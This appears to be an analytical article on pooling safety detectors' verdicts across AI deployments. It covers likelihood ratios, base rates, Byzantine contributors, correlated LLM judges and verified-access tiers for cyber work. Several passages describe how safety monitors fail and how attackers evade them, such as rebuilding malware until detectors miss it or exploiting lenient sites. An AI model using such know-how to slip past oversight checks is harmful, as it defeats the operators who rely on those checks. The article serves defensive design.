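# Combining safety judgments from many AI deployments when local and shared verdicts disagree

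## What the deployments are judging, and why their verdicts conflict

Organisations that run AI systems have to tell harmful uses from harmless ones, and they often do it alone. A **deployment** is one installation of an AI system with its own users, data and operator. Examples include a hospital's AI assistant for staff, a school's AI tutor, and a software firm's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own by calling other programs), which write and install code. Each deployment has a detector, a program that inspects user requests, tools and agents' planned actions, and raises an alert when one looks harmful. The detector may be a list of rules, a small classifier or a second language model, but its error rate matters more here.

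Any one operator has records of only a small part of what attackers try, so operators have good reason to pool their findings. A deployment's **local verdict** is its judgment of harmful or safe, formed from its own evidence before it has anyone else's. Each deployment reports to a common pool, which combines the reports into a **shared verdict** and sends it back to every deployment. If operators look at the shared verdict before they report, their reports repeat it and the pool counts the repetition as new evidence.

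The local detector and the pool usually agree. When they disagree, either the detector has raised an alert over something the pool has cleared, or it has found nothing wrong with a program labeled malicious in the pool. Somebody must then decide which verdict to follow. It is easy to construct cases in which always following the majority does badly, and the same is true of always following the local detector.

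### Error rates, base rates and a network of twenty

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Its **sensitivity** is the probability that it raises an alert on a harmful case, and its **false-positive rate** is the probability that it raises an alert on a harmless one. How often an alert is right also depends on the **base rate**, the share of all cases in a given deployment that are truly harmful. A detector's error rates stay roughly the same across deployments, though a detector trained on English requests will do worse where the users write Tamil. The base rate varies with a deployment's users and with whoever is attacking them.

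The worked example from here on is a network of 20 deployments, each with a detector that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. On average, each detector flags 80 of every 100 harmful cases and 5 of every 100 harmless ones. All 20 deployments report to one pool, which sends one shared verdict back to all of them. The numbers are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic simple. The example does not specify the base rates, whether the 20 detectors make their mistakes independently, or whether all 20 reports are honest.

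### Questions with one true answer and questions with many

Whether a software package is malicious is a **network-wide question**, meaning that it has the same true answer for every deployment. If the package contains code that steals passwords, the hospital's copy and the school's copy both contain it.

Whether a user's request is malicious is a **site-specific question**, meaning that its true answer can differ between deployments. For example, a security tester might ask for a script that tries thousands of passwords against a login page whose owner has hired them to attack it. A pupil who wants to break into the school's grading system might make the same request, word for word. Verdicts of "safe" at the testing firm and "harmful" at the school would both be correct.

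When deployments disagree over a network-wide question, at least one of them is wrong, and evidence from any of them bears on the answer for all. When they disagree over a site-specific question, they may all be right, and more reports do not bring the answer closer. If the password script served an attack in 19 deployments, that reveals little about the person asking for it in the twentieth. Pooling the reports can still provide evidence about the text, for instance that its wording matches a known attack kit, but averaging the 20 verdicts does not settle the question for any one site, because each site is judging a different question.

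Some existing schemes deal almost entirely with network-wide questions. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit host of open-source projects, announced Akrites, a joint effort to fix and disclose vulnerabilities in critical open-source software through a shared response team. Participants include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A flaw in one version of a widely used library is in every copy of that version, so one team can confirm the flaw for everyone, even though the danger depends on how each organisation uses the library.

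The word "harmful" covers both network-wide questions, such as whether a package is malicious, and local ones, such as whether an operator's agents should be free to install it, so operators easily confuse the two.

### Four causes of conflict

Suppose the hospital's deployment is one of the 20, and one of its agents is about to install a package that reads spreadsheet files. The hospital's detector raises an alert, and the local verdict is "harmful", but the shared verdict is "safe". This disagreement could have at least four explanations.

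The hospital may have *different evidence*. Suppose the package's hostile code runs only on machines that hold patient records, such as the hospital's. The hospital's detector caught the package copying files to an outside address, while elsewhere the package only read spreadsheets. The other detectors worked properly, but the hospital had the more informative observation. In another case, the pool might have it. Attackers can create this mismatch on purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild the malware until they no longer detected it. Two deployments can therefore hold different versions of what is in effect the same tool, and a detector that catches one version may miss the other.

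Deployments with the same evidence can also disagree because their *base rates* differ. For example, every detector in the network may raise the same alert over the same lines of code in a package. But attackers keep targeting the hospital by planting look-alike packages where its agents search, so one in five of the unfamiliar packages they find is malicious. At the software firm, one in a thousand is. The hospital's operator therefore reasonably concludes that the alert is probably correct, while the firm's operator reasonably concludes that it is probably a false alarm. They are judging the same package, so one of them is wrong. Before deciding, the firm would want to know that someone has been planting packages of this kind.

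*Different standards of harm* can divide operators who agree on every fact. Suppose the package sends usage statistics, including the names of opened files, to its maker. The software firm considers this a nuisance, but the hospital considers it a breach of confidentiality because its file names contain patients' names. Further testing will not resolve the disagreement, because the two agree about what the package does and differ only in what their rules allow. Whether the package is acceptable therefore depends on the site, although it looked like a question for the whole network.

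Finally, some reports may come from *faulty or lying contributors*. The package's author may control several deployments and vouch for it through all of them. Or a botched update may have left some detectors unable to raise any alert, so they report "safe" whatever they examine. The hospital's own detector could also be broken.

The usual term for such a participant is a **Byzantine contributor**, one that may send arbitrary or false reports through malice, compromise or malfunction, and that nobody can identify in advance. The term goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which deals with computer systems in which a broken component may give conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper describes the problem in terms of generals of the Byzantine army camped around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger and must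 agree on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors. In the formal version, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants. A solution must guarantee that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

The term covers both liars and broken machines, which suits a pool because a false report seldom reveals which of the two sent it. The deployments' problem is harder than the generals' in one respect, because the deployments' verdict also has to be correct. Those two conditions require loyal lieutenants to act alike, but the order they follow can still be unwise, just as a network can agree unanimously about a package and be wrong. Mathematics gives fairly precise answers about how many false reports a pool can tolerate, but even an honest participant can become a source of them. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals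 stole a company's keys to an AI service from the company's software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief with the right credentials could send reports to a pool in the same way, under an honest operator's name.

All four causes look the same to the hospital's operator, who sees one verdict of "alert" and another of "safe", but they call for different responses. Evidence that others lack should go to the pool. A difference in base rates calls for a correction, a difference in standards calls for a local rule that the pool does not override, and suspected false reports call for some way of discounting them. The causes can also occur together. A hospital under attack, for example, is likely to have unusual evidence, a high base rate and strict rules.

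### The pools that exist and the one under discussion

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker NVIDIA had launched a week earlier, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for pooling findings about AI systems that is still a draft. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first version. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and make recommendations from what it learned. The draft principles call for analysis that seeks lessons rather than blame, reviews of the whole system (including the model, its tools, human staff and suppliers), guidance that organisations can verify for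 themselves, and independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. The precedent is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential channel for reporting mishaps in flight.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what members would have to report. An event counts if an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Some near misses count too. Members would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Much of this list depends on authorisation, which varies by site, so the same intrusion can be a reportable incident in one place and a paid security test in another. A reviewer can tell the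 two apart by checking the permissions, but not from a verdict alone.

SAFE would give a member four business days to file an initial report, 30 days to publish a preliminary account where appropriate, and 90 days to provide an update on repairs. This is too slow to help an agent waiting to install a package. Under the proposal, however, SAFE could also publish detection rules and machine-readable policies, which would take effect as soon as an operator installed them. An operator who installs a detection rule accepts the pool's shared verdict in advance on every case the rule matches, and discovers the conflict when the rule blocks something that is harmless at that site.

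There is reason to expect such conflicts. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in support of the scheme. Krell observes that agents' failures are often behavioural and vary from run to run, with no signature to match, and expects the most valuable reports to concern near misses, which nobody publishes at present. If Krell is right, members will mostly be exchanging judgments about conduct, and honest people disagree about conduct far more than about whether two files are identical. The membership would also be broad. *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) lists model developers, business customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, cloud providers and government bodies among the proposed participants,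 and it would be surprising if they all agreed on what counts as harm.

Companies may not report candidly. The draft offers no formal legal protection to a company that discloses damaging details, as Axios points out, although an NVIDIA security executive told the outlet that there had been "very little pushback". A pool that relies on such reports will have gaps, and its designers should not count a missing report as a "safe" verdict.

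SAFE was still at the consultation stage in September 2026. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and its home page after the move, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as the current request for comments. Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not members of the Alliance, as the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted in August and The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported in September.

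Those two companies do share findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also includes Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as signs of an attempt to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or hacking. Recipients may use the material only for listed safety and security purposes. An earlier progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have already exchanged vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks. The Forum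 credits the exchange with concrete improvements in members' security, though it gives no figures, and plans to try the arrangement with other AI companies. Anthropic reports that it passed on intelligence from the misuse cases it uncovered between December 2025 and August 2026 to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

These companies say they mostly exchange raw material, such as attack techniques and indicators of who is behind them. Each recipient must still work out what that material means for its own models and users. The Forum warns against burying participants in noise, by which it means information that lacks context, priorities or clear relevance to the recipient's decision. The word "safe" that the hospital received was noise in this sense, because it came with no indication of what the other 19 had observed, how common malicious packages were among them, or what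 they counted as harm.

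## What to share when harm is common in one deployment and rare in another

A verdict of "harmful" or "safe" depends on what an operator observed, how common harm is at its site, and how serious each kind of mistake is there. Other deployments can use the observation, but if they adopt the verdict, they also adopt a base rate and a weighting of mistakes that are specific to the sender's site.

### From an alert to a decision

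Bayes' rule gives the probability that a case is harmful once an alert has come in, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 1 case in 50 is harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 49. The **likelihood ratio** of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. The rule is then:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

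In the network of 20, an alert's likelihood ratio is the detectors' sensitivity divided by their false-positive rate, 0.8/0.05 = 16. The absence of an alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so it cuts the odds of harm to roughly a fifth of their previous value.

Suppose that 1 in 50 requests to the school's AI tutor is malicious, because pupils test its limits, compared with 1 in 5,000 requests to the hospital's staff assistant. Both detectors raise an alert over the same wording. At the school, the odds of malice rise from 1:49 to 16:49, a probability of about 25%. At the hospital, they rise from 1:4,999 to 16:4,999, a probability of about 0.3%.

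Whether to block also depends on what mistakes cost. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. If the probability of harm is p, blocking costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and allowing costs p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper whenever

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the **cost threshold**. If both operators think a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1%. The school should block the request and the hospital should allow it. Both decisions are correct, even though the operators use the same detector, weigh the two errors the same way and see the same text.

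The table shows what each policy would cost, counting one false block as one unit.

| Per 100,000 requests | School | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 2,000 | 20 |
| Malicious requests flagged | 1,600 | 16 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 4,900 | 4,999 |
| Cost of blocking every flagged request | 44,500 | 5,395 |
| Cost of allowing every request | 198,000 | 1,980 |

The hospital's expected loss would be nearly three times as high if it copied the school's policy instead of ignoring its own detector. The school's expected loss would be more than four times as high as necessary if it copied the hospital's policy. Given the loss assigned to each type of error, a single alert justifies blocking wherever more than about 1 request in 1,600 is malicious.

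An operator can be right to act on an alert that it believes is probably false. At the software firm, 1 unfamiliar package in 1,000 is malicious, and an alert raises that probability to 1.6%. The flagged package is almost certainly harmless, but 1.6% is above the threshold for acting, so the firm's agents should not install it.

### Why likelihood ratios travel better than verdicts

Pooled verdicts can mislead even when every contributor is honest and competent. Suppose 1 in 5 of the unfamiliar packages that the hospital's agents find is malicious. (Base rates are specific to a site and a kind of case, so the hospital can have few malicious requests and many malicious packages.) Even when its detector doesn't flag a package, the probability of harm is 5%, five times the threshold for blocking. The hospital should therefore block every unfamiliar package, flagged or not, so its verdict of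 "harmful" carries no information about the package (a likelihood ratio of 1). The software firm blocks only the packages that its detector flags, so its verdict of "harmful" has a likelihood ratio of 16. A pool that counts each verdict as one vote gives them equal weight.

A shared probability is usable only together with the base rate behind it. The school's figure of 25% already contains the school's base rate, and a hospital that used it unadjusted would block a request that it ought to allow. If the school also reports that it started from 1 in 50, the hospital can divide the school's final odds of 16:49 by its starting odds of 1:49 and recover the likelihood ratio of 16.

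So a deployment should send either the likelihood ratio or the evidence itself with the detector's error rates, and each receiver should apply its own base rate and decision threshold. Sending the evidence is better where confidentiality permits, because a receiver with the file or the agent's log can run a different detector on it or apply a different definition of harm. The hospital regards a package that transmits file names as harmful and the software firm does not, so a likelihood ratio computed under the firm's definition doesn't measure how strongly the evidence indicates harm as the hospital defines it.

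Network-wide questions, unlike site-specific ones, need one more step. Once the hospital and the firm know they hold the same file, they cannot both keep starting from their own base rates of 1 in 5 and 1 in 1,000. Those rates describe the packages each site's agents come across, and where a package was found is evidence about it. The hospital should therefore report where it found the file, and the firm should raise its starting odds accordingly.

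### Error rates also change between sites

The calculations so far use 0.8 and 0.05 for every site, but several measurements from 2026 suggest that the false-positive rate, in particular, often varies between sites.

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Operators usually choose a threshold that flags a small, fixed share of harmless traffic. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of seven safety monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from another such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Karne had filtered in the same way. Flagging only 1% of those prompts required thresholds so strict that they flagged just 0.2% to 0.5%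 of the WildChat prompts. If a monitor caught 80% of harmful requests in both places, an alert would have a likelihood ratio of 80 on WildChat and between 22 and 40 on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two sets of chatbot users are fairly similar, though 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts.

The change can be much larger. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that raises an alert when an AI agent's email reply copies too much from the messages it retrieved, which can be a sign that a malicious instruction is spreading between agents. Xiao collected 192 harmless replies from each of two OpenAI models and set a threshold for each model that allowed at most three alerts on its replies. Neither set produced any. Xiao then changed the request templates and the format of the retrieved messages, and collected another 192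 harmless replies from each model. The detector flagged 15 (7.8%) from one model and 69 (35.9%) from the other. Because the templates and format changed together, we can't tell which caused the increase. Half of the tasks asked the agent to quote or reuse text, which is probably more copying than ordinary email involves.

For the model with the 7.8% rate, Xiao also had 19 replies that did pass on a planted instruction, and the detector caught one of them at the new alert threshold. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, so an alert was slightly more common on harmless replies than on harmful ones. One catch in 19 is too few to trust the exact figure much, but a receiver who had assumed a ratio of 16 would have been badly misled.

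Sensitivity also varies. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. They set one detector, MTK, to flag 5% of a set of harmless prompts curated by researchers. It then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. When they reset the alert threshold using real users' prompts, the rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, average detection across twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57%.

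An operator who had tested MTK on Llama 2 with curated prompts would have reported a likelihood ratio of about 19. With real users the ratio was about 4, and after the reset it was about 11. The 57% is also an average of very different detection rates, since the detector caught 96% of the jailbreaks collected from public use and 3% of the attacks in Zulu. A detector's sensitivity therefore depends on which attacks a site receives, which attackers partly control.

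A borrowed detector works worst at sites where harmless users discuss the same subjects as attackers. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained five detectors on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing, but one sought harmful help and the other sought help with legitimate work. With their alert thresholds unchanged, the detectors caught between 94% and 100% of the harmful requests and blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of an alert was therefore at most about 1.5, so an alert was almost no evidence of harm. The same detectors seldom blocked anything in a standard set of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, so an operator who tested them only on that set would have missed the problem. Language models wrote the pairs, and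 real traffic at a security-testing firm would be more mixed, but such a firm should still expect its alerts to be much weaker evidence of harm than the school's.

Receivers can correct for part of this themselves. Because nearly all of its traffic is harmless, the hospital can run a shared detector over a few thousand past requests without blocking anything, and the fraction flagged will be very close to the detector's false-positive rate there. The hospital can't measure sensitivity this way, since 5,000 requests contain about one malicious one. Operators would do well to use the pool's sensitivity figures instead, since harmful examples from other sites are the best substitute as long as the reports identify the kind of attack.

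They would also have to repeat the measurement. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that operators seldom learn quickly which cases were truly harmful, so a detector can deteriorate for days or weeks before anyone notices. Leong tested a monitor that compares a detector's recent scores with an earlier sample and warns when the two differ. On mixed traffic like that of a live service, its false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic, so the monitor also has to be calibrated for each site.

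### Base rates are hard to estimate, and attackers can change them

A receiver that applies its own base rate usually needs a separate figure for each kind of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues for weighting a model's failure rates by how often each kind of harmful request occurs. The WildChat figures it uses range from 0.05% of queries for self-harm to 5.9% for sexual content. An alert with a likelihood ratio of 16 would raise these probabilities to 0.8% and 50%. An operator who used one average for both would misjudge both, and the consequences of an error also differ between them.

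When a harm is rare, a single deployment may have too few cases to estimate its rate precisely. Suppose the hospital's staff review 5,000 past requests by hand and find one malicious one. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. The hospital should allow flagged requests if the rate is below about 1 in 1,600 and block them if it is above, so the review isn't enough to decide between the two. Adding cases from other deployments can make the estimate more reliable if those deployments really are similar to the hospital's.

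Counting alerts takes less work than reviewing requests, but the operator must know the detector's false-positive rate very precisely, and most operators do not. At the hospital the detector flags 5.015% of all requests, and it would flag 5% if none were malicious. If the false-positive rate were really 5.1% and the operator believed it was 5%, the operator would mistake the extra false alarms for attacks, estimate that 1 request in 650 was malicious instead of 1 in 5,000, and start blocking.

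A deployment's base rate also depends on its policy. An attacker who discovers that the hospital lets flagged requests through has a reason to use a hospital account. The hospital receives about 20 malicious requests in every 100,000 and should begin to block flagged ones when there are more than about 63. An attacker could therefore add some 43 before even a perfectly informed operator would change the rule, and many more while the operator relies on an old count. Sharing likelihood ratios helps a little because deployments don't have to share their base rates, so someone who breaks into the pool won't find a list of lenient sites, though attackers can still find those sites by trial and error.

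A better defence is to stop treating everyone at a site alike. Requests from a doctor's account on the hospital's network should have different starting odds from requests from an account opened yesterday, provided the hospital can reliably tell them apart.

### Verification as evidence: Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026 OpenAI applied this idea to computer security when it began piloting a programme that loosens its models' safeguards for security workers whose identity it has checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives as the reason that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair the code or from someone preparing to attack it. Xiao proves more generally that if an authorised situation and an unauthorised one present a detector with exactly the same text, any fixed rule that uses only the text must get one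 of them wrong. In Xiao's 64 constructed pairs, such a rule was right in 64 of 128 cases, while consulting the policy gave the right answer in all 128.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verifying a user can change a model's verdict. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, GPT-5.5 refused by default and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still refused when the verified defender then asked it to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for which OpenAI required stronger verification, built the attack and demonstrated it on a test service.

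In August OpenAI expanded the programme, by then called Daybreak, and split it into two tiers. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removed the separate system that screened security requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol itself would still refuse some, such as tests on live systems. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, gave access to a model trained to refuse fewer such requests.

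The tiers now depend on the model as well as the person. Under OpenAI's current published rules, approval for Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, for which an organisation needs Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a still more specialised model in November, and Red customers need separate approval for it. The cost threshold explains this arrangement. A stronger model can do more damage if misused, so C_FN is larger, the threshold is lower, and OpenAI needs better evidence about the user before it allows the same request.

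Even for verified defenders, OpenAI's safeguards continued to block credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a hidden foothold in a system), malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems, according to its May announcement. This may be partly because an identity check confirms who is asking but not whether they have permission to attack a particular target. OpenAI said in the same announcement that wider access would require more confidence about the user, the systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. It has trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, which addresses the concern about targets, but the model still has to rely on researchers to describe that scope truthfully.

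In terms of odds, passing the check is one more piece of evidence, and its value depends on how many attackers also pass. Suppose that 1 in 50 people who ask for a working exploit is malicious, and that the check admits 90% of honest applicants and 1% of malicious ones. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.9, or 1/90. If the detector raises an alert as well, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability of harm is about 0.4%, and with a 1% cost threshold the request should go through. If the check admits 10% of malicious applicants, the probability is 3.5% and the request should not. The dividing line is at about 2.8%, so the check has to turn away some 97% of attackers before it justifies overriding the alert. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its error rates in the sources discussed here.)

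A mistaken approval is also worse than a missed alert, because it covers every later request from that account. Individuals who apply to Daybreak must verify their identity and use a physical security key. The key makes it hard for a thief to take over an approved account with a stolen password, but it does not stop an applicant who was dishonest from the start. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell their access, build it into products or pass it on to outside users, because the low base rate among people it has checked does not extend to their customers. After a mistaken approval, the remaining safeguards are the list of blocked activities, monitoring for misuse and the power to withdraw access. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also kept the number of approved GPT-6 Cyber customers small at first, out of concern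 that the model could "supercharge" attacks in the wrong hands.

Verification can also fail honest users. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reports having approved access and using it daily until it disappeared on 19 August. The user then saw a message on the verification page that their identity could not be confirmed or the account was ineligible. Losing access in the middle of an attack may harm a defender far more than a typical false block, even though the detector did not cause the error.

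A pool that receives reports from verified sites should keep evidence from a request's text separate from evidence about who sent it. A security firm's deployment may allow a request for an exploit entirely because of the firm's credentials, which don't help a school judge the same request. The firm can usefully share the likelihood ratio for the text alone and report separately that it checked who was asking.

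## What a count of reports is worth when contributors share errors or lie

The hospital's detector has raised an alert over the package that reads spreadsheet files, but other deployments are sending "safe" reports. Suppose everyone has the same file and the same definition of harm, so the question is network-wide and either the hospital or the other deployments are wrong. If the contributors are honest and their mistakes are unrelated, two "safe" reports are enough to justify setting the hospital's alert aside. The number needed rises quickly when contributors share errors or lie, and under fairly ordinary assumptions no number is enough.

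### Honest and independent reports

In the network of 20, an alert multiplies the odds of harm by 16 and a "safe" report divides them by 4.75 (0.95/0.2). After one alert and one "safe" report, the odds are 3.4 times their starting value. A second "safe" report lowers them to 0.7 times the starting value, so two "safe" reports outweigh one alert.

"Outweigh" means only that the evidence as a whole no longer points towards harm. Whether to install the package still depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If operators install only when the probability of harm is below 1%, one who started from a probability of 1 in 1,000 could install the package after one "safe" report against its own alert, while one who started from 1 in 5 would need four.

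Alerts from other deployments support the hospital's verdict, and each carries as much weight as about 1.8 "safe" reports. If 8 of the 20 detectors raise an alert and 12 do not, the evidence points to harm, although a majority vote would clear the package.

A famous theorem still supports majority voting. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out for a group choosing between two options. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the votes are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. Under these conditions, a majority vote among three of the example detectors would catch 90% of malicious packages, a vote among five 94%, and a vote among 19 about 99.8%.

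When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. The jailbreak detector mentioned earlier caught 3% of attacks in Zulu, and a majority of three such detectors would catch only about 0.3%, even if their errors were independent. The same detectors can be right more than half the time on another kind of attack, and pooling their votes would then improve detection.

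Independence is the harder premise to satisfy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that it is in fundamental tension with competence, and they doubt the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are infallible. For example, the quickest way to make 20 detectors competent is to give them all the best available model and the latest list of known attacks, but then they will tend to miss the same things.

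Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent only if the truth is the last thing that influences all of them. In a courtroom, the last common influence is usually the evidence that every juror has heard. Reports on a software package can have the same problem. If the package's hostile code runs only on machines that hold patient records, more observers elsewhere would make the network surer of how the package behaves on those observers' machines, but would not show what it does at the hospital.

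### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey statistics turns a set of correlated votes into an **effective number of votes**, the number of fully independent votes that would carry as much information. To use it, give each detector a list with a 1 for every test case it got wrong and a 0 for every case it got right. The correlation between two such lists, written φ, is 0 if the detectors' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For k judges whose mean correlation is φ,

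n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If k votes are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k. If each pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, and n_eff is the number of independent votes whose average would have that same variance. n_eff equals k when φ is 0 and falls to 1 when φ is 1. For values of φ in between, n_eff stays below 1/φ however many judges join.

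*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine language models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the main task, a model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people each had labeled, and treated the majority label as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. The mean φ between models was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31).

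Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would be right about 94% of the time. The actual panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member alone. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. An operator who treats nine matching verdicts as near-certain would therefore be badly overconfident. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human labelers disagreed, explained less than a seventh of the gap between the panel and independent judges on this dataset.

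Adding judges helped very little. Five judges were already worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and the limit for any number of judges, 1/φ, is about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either. The three most correlated pairs were all made up of models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 votes. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike, and all nine models together were worth 1.94 votes.

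More complex ways of combining the votes also did little. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy and also tried a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from how the judges agree. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, even though the accuracy weights used the correct answers, which a working network would seldom have. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with similar errors, closed about a fifth of the gap on one dataset and did worse than a plain majority on another. The results were much the same on two other inference datasets (2.35 and 2.48 effective votes) and on a task of choosing the better of two answers (1.99 effective votes). On each of these, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

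The method carries over to safety verdicts, since any network with labeled cases can compute its own φ, and Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items. The value of 0.39 is less certain to carry over. Kohli tested language inference and preference, warns that correlation may differ for tasks such as code review, and used models that newer ones have since overtaken. People also disagree on many of the test items, although even on those where at least 80% of the labelers agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Whether a package steals passwords is a matter of fact, and deployments can learn more about it by running the package than by reading the same text.

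The correlation may also be higher in security than it was for Kohli's sentences, which were not written to fool anyone. An attacker can test a package against several popular detectors and release the version that passes them all. When attackers do this, an average φ from past cases will understate how often detectors miss the next attack together. Operators should also compute φ separately for malicious and harmless cases. The example detectors err four times as often on malicious packages, so mixing the two kinds would make their errors look correlated even if the detectors erred independently within each kind.

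The formula is also limited because it uses only the correlation between pairs of detectors. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, point out that two networks can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, yet differ greatly in how often a large group errs together. The reliability of a decision that needs many matching reports depends on how often these rare joint failures happen, which n_eff estimates only roughly.

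### Counting sources instead of contributors

Shared errors can sometimes be traced to their causes. A later paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026), proposes listing every source each reviewer depends on, such as a data feed, a document or a tool, and then working out how few separate faults could together affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three of the reviewers read the same outdated data feed, one fault is enough, so the five reviewers offer no more protection against a bad source than one reviewer would.

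He and Yu prove that adding reviewers while keeping the threshold fixed can't increase this number, because any set of faults that could produce three approvals before can still produce them afterwards. To improve protection, the network has to replace reviewers who share sources, find new sources or change the threshold. In their simulation of a rule requiring two approvals out of three, the reviewers approved 97.3% of unsafe actions when all of them read the same faulty evidence. The rate fell only to 96.8% when the reviewers had different model labels, but it fell to 6.7% when three copies of the same model read separate evidence. He and Yu programmed the failure rates themselves, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure how real models behave.

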